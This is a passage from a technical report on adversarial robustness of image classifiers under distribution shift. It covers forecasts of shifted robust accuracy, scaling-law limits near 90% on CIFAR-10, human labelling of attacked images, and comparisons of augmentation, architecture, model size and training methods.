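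Two models show how much this matters. The one-step CIFAR-10 model has 43.3% robust accuracy on the original images and 25.3% on shifted ones, and the best Wide ResNet has 70.7% and 44.4%. These are the paper's figures, which differ by up to 0.1 points from the website's. A raw line through the two points has a slope of 19.1/27.4, or 0.697.

On the probit scale, the ID scores are −0.169 and 0.545, and the OOD scores are −0.665 and −0.141. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.735 and an intercept of −0.541. An ID robust accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.282, so the predicted OOD probit is 0.735 × 1.282 − 0.541 = 0.401, which is a robust accuracy of 65.6%. The table gives both forecasts for several ID scores, all calculated from two published results rather than measured.

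| ID robust accuracy (%) | Forecast from the raw line (%) | Forecast from the probit line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 73.7 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| 80 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| 85 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| 90 | 57.9 | 65.6 |
| 99 | 64.1 | 87.9 |
| 100 | 64.8 | 100 |

Between the two models, the raw and probit forecasts differ by at most about a point. Both lines could therefore fit the existing models with a high R² and still disagree by 24 points at an ID robust accuracy of 99%. The disagreement is larger on ImageNet, where the extrapolation is longer. At an ID robust accuracy of 90%, lines through the ResNet-50 (32.0% ID, 9.2% shifted) and Swin-L (59.8% ID, 23.6% shifted) predict a shifted robust accuracy of 39% on raw axes and 56% on probit axes.

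The existing models provide only weak evidence about which scale is right. If the probit line were correct, the slope in raw percentages should increase as models improve, from about 0.60 at the one-step model to 0.84 at the best Wide ResNet. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, it is only about 0.55, which counts against the probit line. On ImageNet, the slope is slightly higher among the ten most robust models (0.54) than in the whole group (0.49). Ten models with different designs and training methods can't settle the question in either case. Miller and colleagues' evidence for probit axes concerns clean accuracy, which may not behave like accuracy under attack.

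Testing more robust models would be the most direct way to tell which of the two forecasts is right, but the models would have to be much more robust than the current best. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entry on RobustBench was still a 2024 model with 73.71% robust accuracy. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. At 73.7%, the raw and probit forecasts differ by half a point, which is less than the usual scatter of models around the line. At 85% they differ by four points, so a handful of models at that level would probably be enough to decide between them.

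An easier but indirect test would be to attack existing models with limits smaller than 8/255, such as 2/255. Robust accuracy on the original images would then be closer to clean accuracy, which is above 90% for the best models, and the same models would cover the range where the two lines diverge. The slope may depend on the attack limit, so a clear result at 2/255 would only suggest what happens at 8/255.

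### Scaling laws for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Both forecasts assume that ID robust accuracy can keep rising. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how far it can rise on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it.

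They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic images from seven versions of three image generators. Each training set held between 5 million and 100 million images. With few exceptions, a model saw each image only once, so more training meant more data. The team measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between synthetic and real images on which lower is better. The seven versions had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. The study took over 200 training runs.

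The main formula has one term for model size, one for data and a constant:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images and *L* the loss on the attacked test set, a measure that combines clean and attacked performance. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five constants to 40 training runs that used images from their best generator. They used three other generator versions to estimate how *B* and *E* change with image quality. The resulting formula also predicted the losses of models trained on images from two versions left out of the fit.

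For ideal synthetic data, with an FID of zero, the fit gave α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and *E* = 0.48. A second regression converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited model size and data, the loss falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which the paper describes as "near 90%". The limit is lower with current synthetic images. At an FID of 1.76, the loss levels off at 0.56, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 84%.

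Progress towards the limit is very slow because the exponents are small. Halving the term for model size takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many parameters, and halving the term for data takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving both terms multiplies it by more than 350. With ten attack steps per image, each step of adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

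Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs) even with unlimited data of ideal quality. That much computation would take 25,000 of the leading processors of the time about 3,000 years. For 10³⁰ FLOPs, their formula gives a model with about 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion images. Their best model had 366 million parameters and used 500 million training samples.

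That model is the 73.71% entry at the top of RobustBench, and it is evidence that the laws work at moderate scale. According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for its training set. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the record-holder. Using more computation produced the 73.71% result. This evidence does not extend to a forecast for 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is several hundred million times the computation of the largest run.

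### How firm the 90% limit is

The limit near 90% depends on the choice of formula, just as the OOD ceiling depends on the choice of axes. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two other formulas. One models more carefully how training on poor synthetic images stops helping, and fits all seven generator versions at once. Its constant for ideal data is 0.52, which would put the limit at 86.8%.

The other alternative is a plain power law, fitted to the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount of computation. It has no constant, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero as computation increases. For images with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ FLOPs, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which converts to about 88% robust accuracy. The main formula predicts 0.61 for the same case, or about 80% robust accuracy, and its predicted loss never falls below 0.56, however much computation is used. The study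 therefore assumes that a limit exists by including a constant in the main formula, and then estimates the limit's value from the data.

The conversion to accuracy is another extrapolation. The regression fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but the models used to fit it had losses well above 0.48. At a loss of zero, it gives a robust accuracy of 126%, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way down to zero loss.

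The laws are also specific to Wide ResNets, one training method and CIFAR-10. No revision of them appears to have been published by October 2026. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a different law, in which the rate of successful attacks falls by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That rate is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, corruptions and artistic renditions, not the result of searching for the worst permitted change to each image, so the law neither confirms nor corrects the limit near 90%. Its straight line also reaches impossible values, with a success rate below zero for models above about 35 billion parameters.

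### Attacked images that people misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a reason why robust accuracy might have a limit below 100%. They studied the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best model. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the original versions.

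On average, the participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had correctly classified all 7,371 images where the attack failed, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

That figure includes about three points from images that people also misread without an attack. The drop of 25 points on 2,629 images amounts to about 660 images, or 6.6% of the test set. A stricter count in the same study gives a similar result. It treats an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the model because the attack had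 produced something that looked like an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

Such images make 100% robust accuracy the wrong target. To reach it, a model would have to label every permitted version of a horse picture as a horse, including versions that people would call a dog, and a model that labelled those versions by what they show would be marked wrong. The limit of 8/255 was originally chosen so that the change would not alter the true label, but for several per cent of CIFAR-10 images, a change within the limit does alter it. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 images from the test, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated score for people rose to 96.46%.

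The 90% estimate for people could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it assumes a perfect human score on the 7,371 images that nobody checked, and some of those may be hard to recognise too. The attack also targeted one particular model, and an attacker who targeted human perception might find misleading versions of many more images. The estimate could be too low because the three labellers had little training and may have missed objects that others would recognise.

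Other work supports an end point below 100% without fixing its value. Some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous even before an attack. Human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the dataset's images, according to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024). An attacker can move such images into another class with a smaller change. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) use this idea to calculate an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that no permitted attack can succeed. They spread each image's probability over all its permitted versions, which increases the overlap between classes, and then calculate the smallest error any classifier could have. Their limit for CIFAR-10 is 67.49%. It falls as the permitted change grows, so it can be compared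 with the 90% only if both allow the same changes.

The scaling law's limit and human accuracy are both near 90%. This agreement is suggestive, because invalid images would cause errors that no amount of scale removes. But the limit is 87% in one variant of the law and 84% with current synthetic data, so the close match depends partly on which variant is used. A model with a human-like score also need not make human-like decisions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that robust ImageNet models can still draw the boundaries between categories in very different places from people.

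### The forecast with a lower end point

With robust accuracy on the original images capped at 90% instead of 100%, the fitted CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ line predicts 59% on shifted images, seven points below the published ceiling. The probit line through the two models predicts about 66%, which happens to equal that ceiling. The choice of scale still matters, but much less than at 99% or 100%, where the probit prediction rises steeply. On either scale, a model that reached the 90% limit on the original images would still fail on at least a third of the shifted images under attack.

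The shifted test sets, which the human study did not cover, must also contain invalid images. Fog and low contrast reduce the differences in brightness that make an object visible, while the attacker can still change every colour value by eight steps. People might therefore score well below 90% on attacked images in fog. If so, part of the gap between 59% and 90% would come from the images rather than the models. A human study on attacked, shifted images could measure that part.

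ImageNet has no comparable estimate of the end point. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures misled people, so ImageNet likely has some invalid images too, but their number under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 is unknown. If the end point were also 90%, the fitted line would give 38% on shifted images instead of 43%.

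## Matched comparisons: which training choices move a model off the line

To find training methods that could beat the forecasts for more robust models, Li and colleagues compared small groups of models that differ mainly in one choice: training data, augmentation, architecture, size or training method. They took nearly all of these models from published work and did not retrain them under the same conditions.

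When one model has higher robust accuracy on shifted images than another, the gain splits into two terms:

$$\Delta R_{\mathrm{OOD}} = b\,\Delta R_{\mathrm{ID}} + \Delta\mathrm{AER}$$

Here *b* is the slope of the line, about 0.71 for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 0.49 for ImageNet models. The term *b*ΔR_ID is movement along the line, the gain expected from any method that raises robust accuracy on the original images by ΔR_ID. ΔAER is movement relative to the line, upward if positive and downward if negative. Only a change in AER alters the forecasts. If every future CIFAR-10 model had an AER of +2, the predicted ceiling would rise from 66% to 68%.

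### Extra training data

Extra data moves models almost entirely along the line. A WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.2% on the original images and 35.9% on shifted ones. The same architecture reaches 66.2% and 42.8% with extra synthetic images, and 66.0% and 42.6% with extra real images. AER rises only from 0.30 to 0.74 with synthetic data and to 0.71 with real data. Synthetic data adds 6.9 points on shifted images, and the line predicts 6.4 of them from the gain on the original images.

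The gain from extra training data is still one of the largest in the benchmark's comparisons, and users benefit from it whichever term it comes from. But models trained with extra data follow the same line as models trained without it, so extra data is no reason to revise the forecasts.

The model trained with real data has higher clean accuracy on shifted images than the model trained with synthetic data (73.2% versus 70.7%). The leaderboard lists the two models under different papers, so their training may differ in other ways too.

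### Data augmentation

Li and colleagues trained two networks, a ViT-B and a WRN-34-10, with each of six image augmentation schemes. Random cropping, the baseline, shifts the picture within its frame. Cutout blanks out a square, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. TrivialAugment applies one random transformation at a random strength, while AutoAugment applies combinations that an automated search selected. IDBH combines cropping, changes of colour and shape, and erasing, at strengths chosen for adversarial training.

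| Augmentation | ViT-B: robust accuracy, ID → shifted (%) | ViT-B: AER | WRN-34-10: robust accuracy, ID → shifted (%) | WRN-34-10: AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 47.0 → 28.9 | +0.54 | 52.4 → 31.6 | −0.61 |
| Cutout | 49.6 → 30.7 | +0.56 | 53.3 → 31.0 | −1.76 |
| CutMix | 47.5 → 29.9 | +1.27 | 53.9 → 31.7 | −1.50 |
| TrivialAugment | 46.6 → 29.6 | +1.54 | 54.2 → 32.9 | −0.47 |
| AutoAugment | 48.1 → 29.8 | +0.69 | 55.1 → 32.2 | −1.90 |
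| IDBH | 51.6 → 32.1 | +0.54 | 55.6 → 33.0 | −1.41 |

Li and colleagues averaged results over the two networks and concluded that every advanced scheme except TrivialAugment lowers AER under dataset shift, but the results differ between the networks. On the Wide ResNet, four of the five advanced schemes lower AER by 0.8 to 1.3 points. On the ViT-B, none lowers it, and CutMix and TrivialAugment raise it.

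Li and colleagues found unusual losses under noise with AutoAugment and IDBH, which may explain part of the fall in AER on the Wide ResNet. They can't explain all of it, because Cutout lowers AER almost as much as AutoAugment without causing such losses.

A scheme with a lower AER can still be a good choice. IDBH has the highest shifted robust accuracy on both networks because it raises robust accuracy on the original images the most. On the Wide ResNet, though, TrivialAugment does almost as well on shifted images while scoring 1.4 points lower on the original ones. Choosing by the original score is risky, because on the same network Cutout gains 0.9 points on the original images but loses 0.5 points on the shifted ones.

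### Architecture

The benchmark's architecture comparison covers four ImageNet models from a single team. ConvNeXt is a ResNet redesigned with ideas from vision transformers such as ViT and Swin. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy, ID → shifted (%) | AER | Gain over ResNet-152 along the line | Gain above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
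| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6 → 14.1 | −1.26 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 56.0 → 21.7 | +0.33 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.3 → 21.5 | −0.07 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 45.9 → 18.0 | +1.51 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

ViT-B is the only one of the three newer designs whose gain on shifted data comes mostly from being above the line, rather than from higher robust accuracy on the original images. Its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher than ResNet-152's on the original images and 3.9 points higher on shifted data. ViT-B also has a higher AER than the Wide ResNet under all six CIFAR-10 augmentation schemes, by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

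ViT-B is not the best model under shift on either dataset. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both beat it by more than three points on shifted ImageNet images, and the Wide ResNet beats it on shifted CIFAR-10 images with every augmentation. A ViT-B that kept its AER and matched the others on the original images would be an improvement, but these models don't show whether that is possible.

Architecture seems to explain only part of these differences. Among other ImageNet models on the leaderboard, the AER calculated from the same line is about +2.7 for a ViT-B from another team, −1.5 for a second Swin-B, and −1.6 for XCiT-L12. The two Swin-B models share an architecture, but the gap between their AERs is as large as the gains of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B over ResNet-152.

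Training recipes could plausibly move a model off the line, since they have large effects on robust accuracy on the original images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the recipe of a small ConvNeXt step by step. With random starting weights and basic augmentation, its robust accuracy was 37.1%. Starting from a network that already classified ordinary ImageNet pictures well raised this to 41.6%. Heavy augmentation then raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 50 raised it to 48.6%. Together, these changes added 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.4-point difference between ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B.

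A training recipe can reverse the ranking of two architectures. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a small XCiT with the usual recipe for vision transformers and got a robust accuracy of 28.7%, against 35.5% for a ResNet-50. Their own recipe, which uses light augmentation, stronger weight decay and an attack limit that grows during training, raised the XCiT's robust accuracy by 13.1 points to 41.8%.

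The two studies also disagree about heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four heavy schemes on 100 ImageNet classes, and found that using none of the schemes gave 3.8 points more robust accuracy than using all four. Singh and colleagues gained about five points from heavy augmentation on ConvNeXt if training started from a good ordinary classifier, but it made almost no difference on a small ViT. Comparing finished models can't isolate an effect that depends this much on the starting weights and the network.

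### Model size

Li and colleagues compared three model sizes in each of three families. The ConvNeXt models in this comparison have a convolutional stem, which uses a few small convolutional layers in place of the usual first step of cutting the image into patches.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | Smallest model, ID → shifted (%) | Largest model, ID → shifted (%) | AER from smallest to largest |
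|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 36 to 415 | 60.9 → 38.5 | 64.8 → 41.4 | +0.35, +0.35, +0.42 |
| ResNet (ImageNet) | 26 to 60 | 32.0 → 9.2 | 43.6 → 14.1 | −0.53, −1.08, −1.26 |
| ConvNeXt (ImageNet) | 50 to 198 | 52.7 → 19.4 | 57.8 → 23.1 | −0.42, +0.26, +0.80 |

The largest model has the highest shifted robust accuracy in every family, by 2.9 to 4.9 points over the smallest. Most of this gain is what the line predicts from the larger models' higher robust accuracy on the original data. Li and colleagues also conclude that scaling up improves AER under dataset shift. Averaged over the families, AER does rise, but only by 0.2 points, from −0.2 to 0.0. It rises by 1.2 points for ConvNeXt, falls by 0.7 for ResNet and barely changes for Wide ResNet.

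Some of the disagreement between the two ImageNet families may come from fitting a straight line in raw percentages. If the true relation curves upward, as a straight line on probit axes would when plotted in raw percentages, models in the middle of the range fall below the fitted line and the strongest models fall above it. Larger ResNets are closer to the middle of the range, while larger ConvNeXts are closer to the top.

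The probit line from the previous section gives a rough check, since it passes through only two models, ResNet-50 and Swin-L. Measured from that line, the ResNets' fall shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 points and the ConvNeXts' rise from 1.2 to 0.6, so the effect of size on AER depends on the axes. ViT-B's lead over ResNet-152 stays at 2.8 points, so curvature can't explain it.

The comparison stops at 415 million parameters and does not cover web-scale training. Within its range, larger models are more robust on shifted images mainly because they are more robust on the original ones.

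### Training methods

The benchmark paper singles out four training methods as promising ways to beat the predicted robustness. They work quite differently:

- Variation regularisation (VR) adds a penalty for the largest difference between the model's outputs on two permitted versions of the same image.
- Hypersphere embedding (HE) rescales the model's internal description of an image, and the weights that stand for each class, to length one. The scores then depend only on the angles between them.
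- Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each training image its own attack limit, in order to push the image as far as possible from the point where the model changes its answer.
- Adaptive smoothing (AS) mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one, and a further small network sets the proportions for each image.

Most of the four methods were designed for purposes other than dataset shift, and the results differ sharply between the two kinds of shift. Each table cell gives the baseline's value, then the method's. AER under threat shift uses the same subtraction, but for six unfamiliar attacks on the original images. It has its own line, which fits poorly for some of those attacks.

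| Method | Clean accuracy, ID (%) | Robust accuracy, ID (%) | Robust accuracy, shifted (%) | AER, dataset shift | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 86.5, 72.7 | 52.4, 49.9 | 31.6, 31.8 | −0.6, +1.5 | −2.8, +6.6 |
| HE | 85.3, 85.1 | 53.5, 53.8 | 32.1, 32.5 | −0.9, −0.7 | −1.9, +16.2 |
| MMA | 80.4, 84.4 | 39.0, 41.9 | 22.2, 24.7 | −0.4, 0.0 | −1.3, +10.7 |
| AS | 91.1, 95.2 | 66.0, 69.5 | 42.6, 43.3 | +0.7, −1.0 | −1.7, +9.4 |

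Under threat shift, HE, MMA and AS reach an AER of 9 to 16 points, which is 11 to 18 points above their baselines. Under dataset shift, HE and MMA gain less than half a point over their baselines, and AS falls 1.7 points below its baseline. The paper's summary lists HE, MMA, AS and VR as methods that could exceed the prediction, but under dataset shift this applies only to VR.

Some of the MMA model's large gain under threat shift could come from attacks that missed adversarial examples. Li and colleagues had to switch to a stronger attack on the original images for this model and one other, but they report no such check for the attacks that neither norm describes.

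AS also has an unusual baseline. The AS model combines a WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152, whereas the baseline is a single WRN-70-16, and far from the strongest one. The best WRN-70-16 on the leaderboard beats AS in robust accuracy by about a point on both the original and the shifted images. AS has higher clean accuracy, by two points on the original images and three on the shifted ones.

VR does move models above the line, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Its baseline in the table has the same scores as the WRN-34-10 with random cropping, so the baseline may not share VR's architecture. The pair of ResNet-18 models from the first section is a fairer comparison. There, VR adds 1.5 points of AER and 1.2 points of shifted robust accuracy, but clean accuracy falls from 83.4% to 72.9% on the original images and from 64.6% to 56.4% on shifted ones.

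On shifted images, 56% of VR's correct answers stay correct under attack, compared with 47% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The penalty seems to leave the model with fewer correct answers but larger margins, so its robust accuracy may fall less when a shift reduces those margins.

Two models trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) fit this explanation. PAT uses a neural network to measure how different an attacked image is from the original, and limits that difference instead of limiting the pixel changes directly. PAT-AlexNet measures the difference with a separate network, and PAT-Self measures it with the model being trained. Both models reach 16.8% robust accuracy on shifted images. PAT-AlexNet has the higher AER (+1.6 against +0.3) only because its robust accuracy on the original images is lower (28.6% against 30.4%). Its clean accuracy is also lower (71.6% against 82.4%).

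The remaining alternatives do little to move a model off the line. Adversarial contrastive learning, which learns partly without labels, has an AER of +0.1, close to the +0.2 of ordinary adversarial training on the same ResNet-18. Models trained on several attacks at once, or on combined attacks such as recolouring plus pixel changes, have AERs between −0.8 and +0.1.

### Methods that aim at both attacks and shifts

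CARD-Deck, by Diffenderfer and colleagues, is the corruption-trained model with 83.5% clean accuracy and 0.5% robust accuracy on shifted images. It combines pruned networks, which keep only a fraction of their weights. Different networks train on different augmentations, and for each test image CARD-Deck uses the networks whose training images resemble it most. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists it among methods that combine augmentations through ensembles.

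On ordinary effective robustness, which uses clean accuracy, CARD-Deck is 5.4 points above the line for adversarially trained models, the best result in its comparison. AER is not useful for CARD-Deck because its robust accuracy on the original images is 1.0%, for which the robust line would predict an impossible value of about −4.5% on shifted images. PLAT, another leading method against corruptions, has 80.3% clean accuracy on shifted images and no robust accuracy.

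MSD+REx tries to join the two aims in training. MSD is a form of adversarial training whose attack chooses among several norms at each step. REx (risk extrapolation) is a method for learning from several domains, meaning sources of data. It adds to the total loss a penalty on how much the loss varies between domains:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m)$$

*L*ᵢ is the loss on domain *i*, and β is the weight of the penalty. The idea is that a model with equal losses on all known domains is more likely to perform well on a new one. MSD+REx treats each type of attack as a domain.

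MSD+REx did worse than ordinary adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained with it has 43.3% robust accuracy on the original images and 26.2% on shifted ones, compared with 49.4% and 30.2% for the PGD-trained ResNet-18. Its AER is +0.5 against +0.2, so its lower robust accuracy on the original images accounts for the whole loss under shift. All of its training domains use the same unshifted images, and nothing in its training resembles fog or a new camera. Li and colleagues suggest using groups of images as the domains instead, and still consider the combination promising.

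RobustAugMix joins the aims more directly. AugMix blends several altered versions of a training image and penalises the model if its predictions for the original and the blends disagree. As *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) explains, RobustAugMix puts an attacked image in place of one of the blends:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{JSD}}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(g(x)),f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big]$$

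*L*_CE is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, *g*(*x*) is the blend, *x* + δ* is the attacked image, and *L*_JSD measures the disagreement among the three predictions. The paper reports that the method kept its resistance to noise and attacks on X-ray images but gave up some robust accuracy to keep clean accuracy high. The objective includes blended images and attacked images but no image that is both blended and attacked, which is the case OOD robust accuracy measures. Adversarial training with ordinary augmentation, as in the comparison of six schemes, does attack the altered images.

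### How large a difference has to be

None of the benchmark's matched comparisons has error bars, and most have only one model per option. The baselines give some idea of how much AER varies between models. Li and colleagues use five CIFAR-10 models as ordinary adversarial training baselines, all trained without extra data. Their AERs are −0.88, −0.61, −0.39, +0.2 and +0.30. The models differ in architecture and in who trained them, but none uses a special method for shifted images. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as those for extra data, HE and MMA, are well within this range.

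Random error from the test images is smaller. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the smallest of the natural sets, together add about 0.2 points of standard error to one model's shifted score, and less to a comparison of two models on the same images. Variation between training runs could matter more, but nobody measured it here. The HAT model that collapsed under noise lost about three points of shifted robust accuracy to a fault that other models trained with the same method don't have.

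By this standard, the ViT and VR results are the most credible, since each appears in more than one comparison and is one to three points in size. Both could still partly reflect the training recipe. Retraining each option several times with everything else fixed would settle this, which would take modest compute for CIFAR-10 and considerable compute for ImageNet.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

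Later work offers few chances to repeat the test, because researchers often still measure attacks and shifts separately. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) runs AutoAttack on the standard test set and has a separate benchmark of seven shifted ImageNet sets. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its adversarially trained model gains 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C, but the gain is in plain accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) likewise gives separate results for corrupted medical images and for AutoAttack.

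*TAROT* (2025) attacks images from the new source during training. An ordinary classifier predicts labels for these images, and the robust model trains on attacked versions of them. The method needs images from the new source in advance, so it can't show how a model performs under a shift its developers did not foresee.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) matches the benchmark more closely. Its method, SAFT, starts from a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet and adapts it to CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. During one preliminary epoch, SAFT records the size of the adversarial loss gradient for each weight. It then trains only the 3.6% of weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest. Wang and colleagues compared SAFT with training all weights and with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. All robust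 accuracies in the table are for a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Test images | All weights (%) | LoRA (%) | SAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | 22.5 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.9 |

SAFT is only 0.8 points ahead of full training on the original images, but 1.8 to 3.2 points ahead on the shifted ones. If the slope for these shifts is no greater than one, movement along the line explains at most 0.8 points of that lead. LoRA is more striking because it is two points behind full training on the original images but ahead of it on all three shifted sets. Wang and colleagues did not fit a line or calculate AER, but movement along any rising line can't produce this reversal.

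As with VR, the models that keep more of their robust accuracy under shift have lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, clean accuracy is 72.8% with full training, 70.0% with SAFT and 66.5% with LoRA.

The gaps on CINIC-10 and the corrupted images are larger than expected from sampling error, but they come from one comparison without error bars. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, which lowers the scores on the original images by a further 2.4 to 3.0 points, depending on the method. If AutoAttack had similar effects on the shifted images, SAFT would stay ahead.

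A bigger concern is that the baseline may be weak. Wang and colleagues' ViT-B with all weights trained has 41.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the benchmark's ViT-B trained with random cropping has 47.0% under an attack of nearly the same strength. Wang and colleagues suggest that training few weights reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. If so, training all the weights but stopping earlier might bring part of the same benefit.

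## Evidence from large models and large pretraining datasets

The matched comparisons stopped at 415 million parameters and included no models trained on web-scale data. Larger models might stay on the line or rise above it. Finding out requires attacking large models on shifted images, and none of the following studies reports such attacks in its main experiments. They measure accuracy under attack on original images or plain accuracy on changed ones, so their evidence about the line is indirect.

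### What adversarial training costs on unattacked shifted images

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares 55 ImageNet models from eight architecture families in the ARES-Bench benchmark. Some models had ordinary training on ImageNet. Others were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, or with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. The rest had adversarial training, nearly all with the usual limit of 4/255. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on ten unattacked test sets and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

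The table compares ordinary with adversarial training for four of the networks. It includes three test sets not yet described in this report. ImageNet-V shows objects from viewpoints selected by an attack method to mislead classifiers, ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs altered to have the look of other pictures.

| Test set | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | ViT-B |
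|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 78.2 → 72.4 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ObjectNet | 20.0 → 13.0 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.4 → 5.4 | 41.3 → 14.1 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 11.4 → 8.9 |
| ImageNet-V | 14.8 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 12.8 | 20.2 → 11.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C (score) | 30.7 → 24.4 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.5 → 47.2 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
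| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.9 → 29.9 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 23.7 → 35.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.3 → 16.7 | 23.9 → 25.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 | 10.9 → 22.2 |
| Average of all ten sets | 38.0 → 35.8 | 51.0 → 44.4 | 46.7 → 42.0 | 35.8 → 39.1 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers, except on ImageNet-C, the set of 15 corruptions, where the score is 100% minus the model's error relative to AlexNet, an older network. The average includes two test sets closely related to the validation set that the table omits.

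Liu and colleagues conclude that every architecture faces an inherent trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural shifts, although the ten-set average falls for every architecture they compared except ViT. They suspect that attacked images help ViT as extra augmentation would, because its design assumes less about images than the others do.

The trade-off depends heavily on the choice of test sets. Adversarial training raises accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures for all four networks, and lowers it on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a greater reliance on shape. When they filtered fine detail out of the images, the adversarially trained networks needed less of that detail to classify the images correctly. These networks do better on drawings because a drawing keeps an object's shape but loses its texture, whereas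 an unusual viewpoint changes the shape itself.

Part of the fall also comes from lost clean accuracy. An adversarially trained Swin-S and an ordinary ViT-B both score 75.8% on the ImageNet validation set, but the Swin-S has a higher ten-set average (40.6% against 35.8%). It leads by 20 points on ImageNet-R and 2 on ObjectNet, but trails by 2.5 on ImageNet-V. An ordinary ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy beats the Swin-S by about two points on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, and trails it by 17 on ImageNet-R. These pairs differ in architecture, so they are only a rough check, but they agree with Taori and colleagues' results for adversarially trained networks on video frames.

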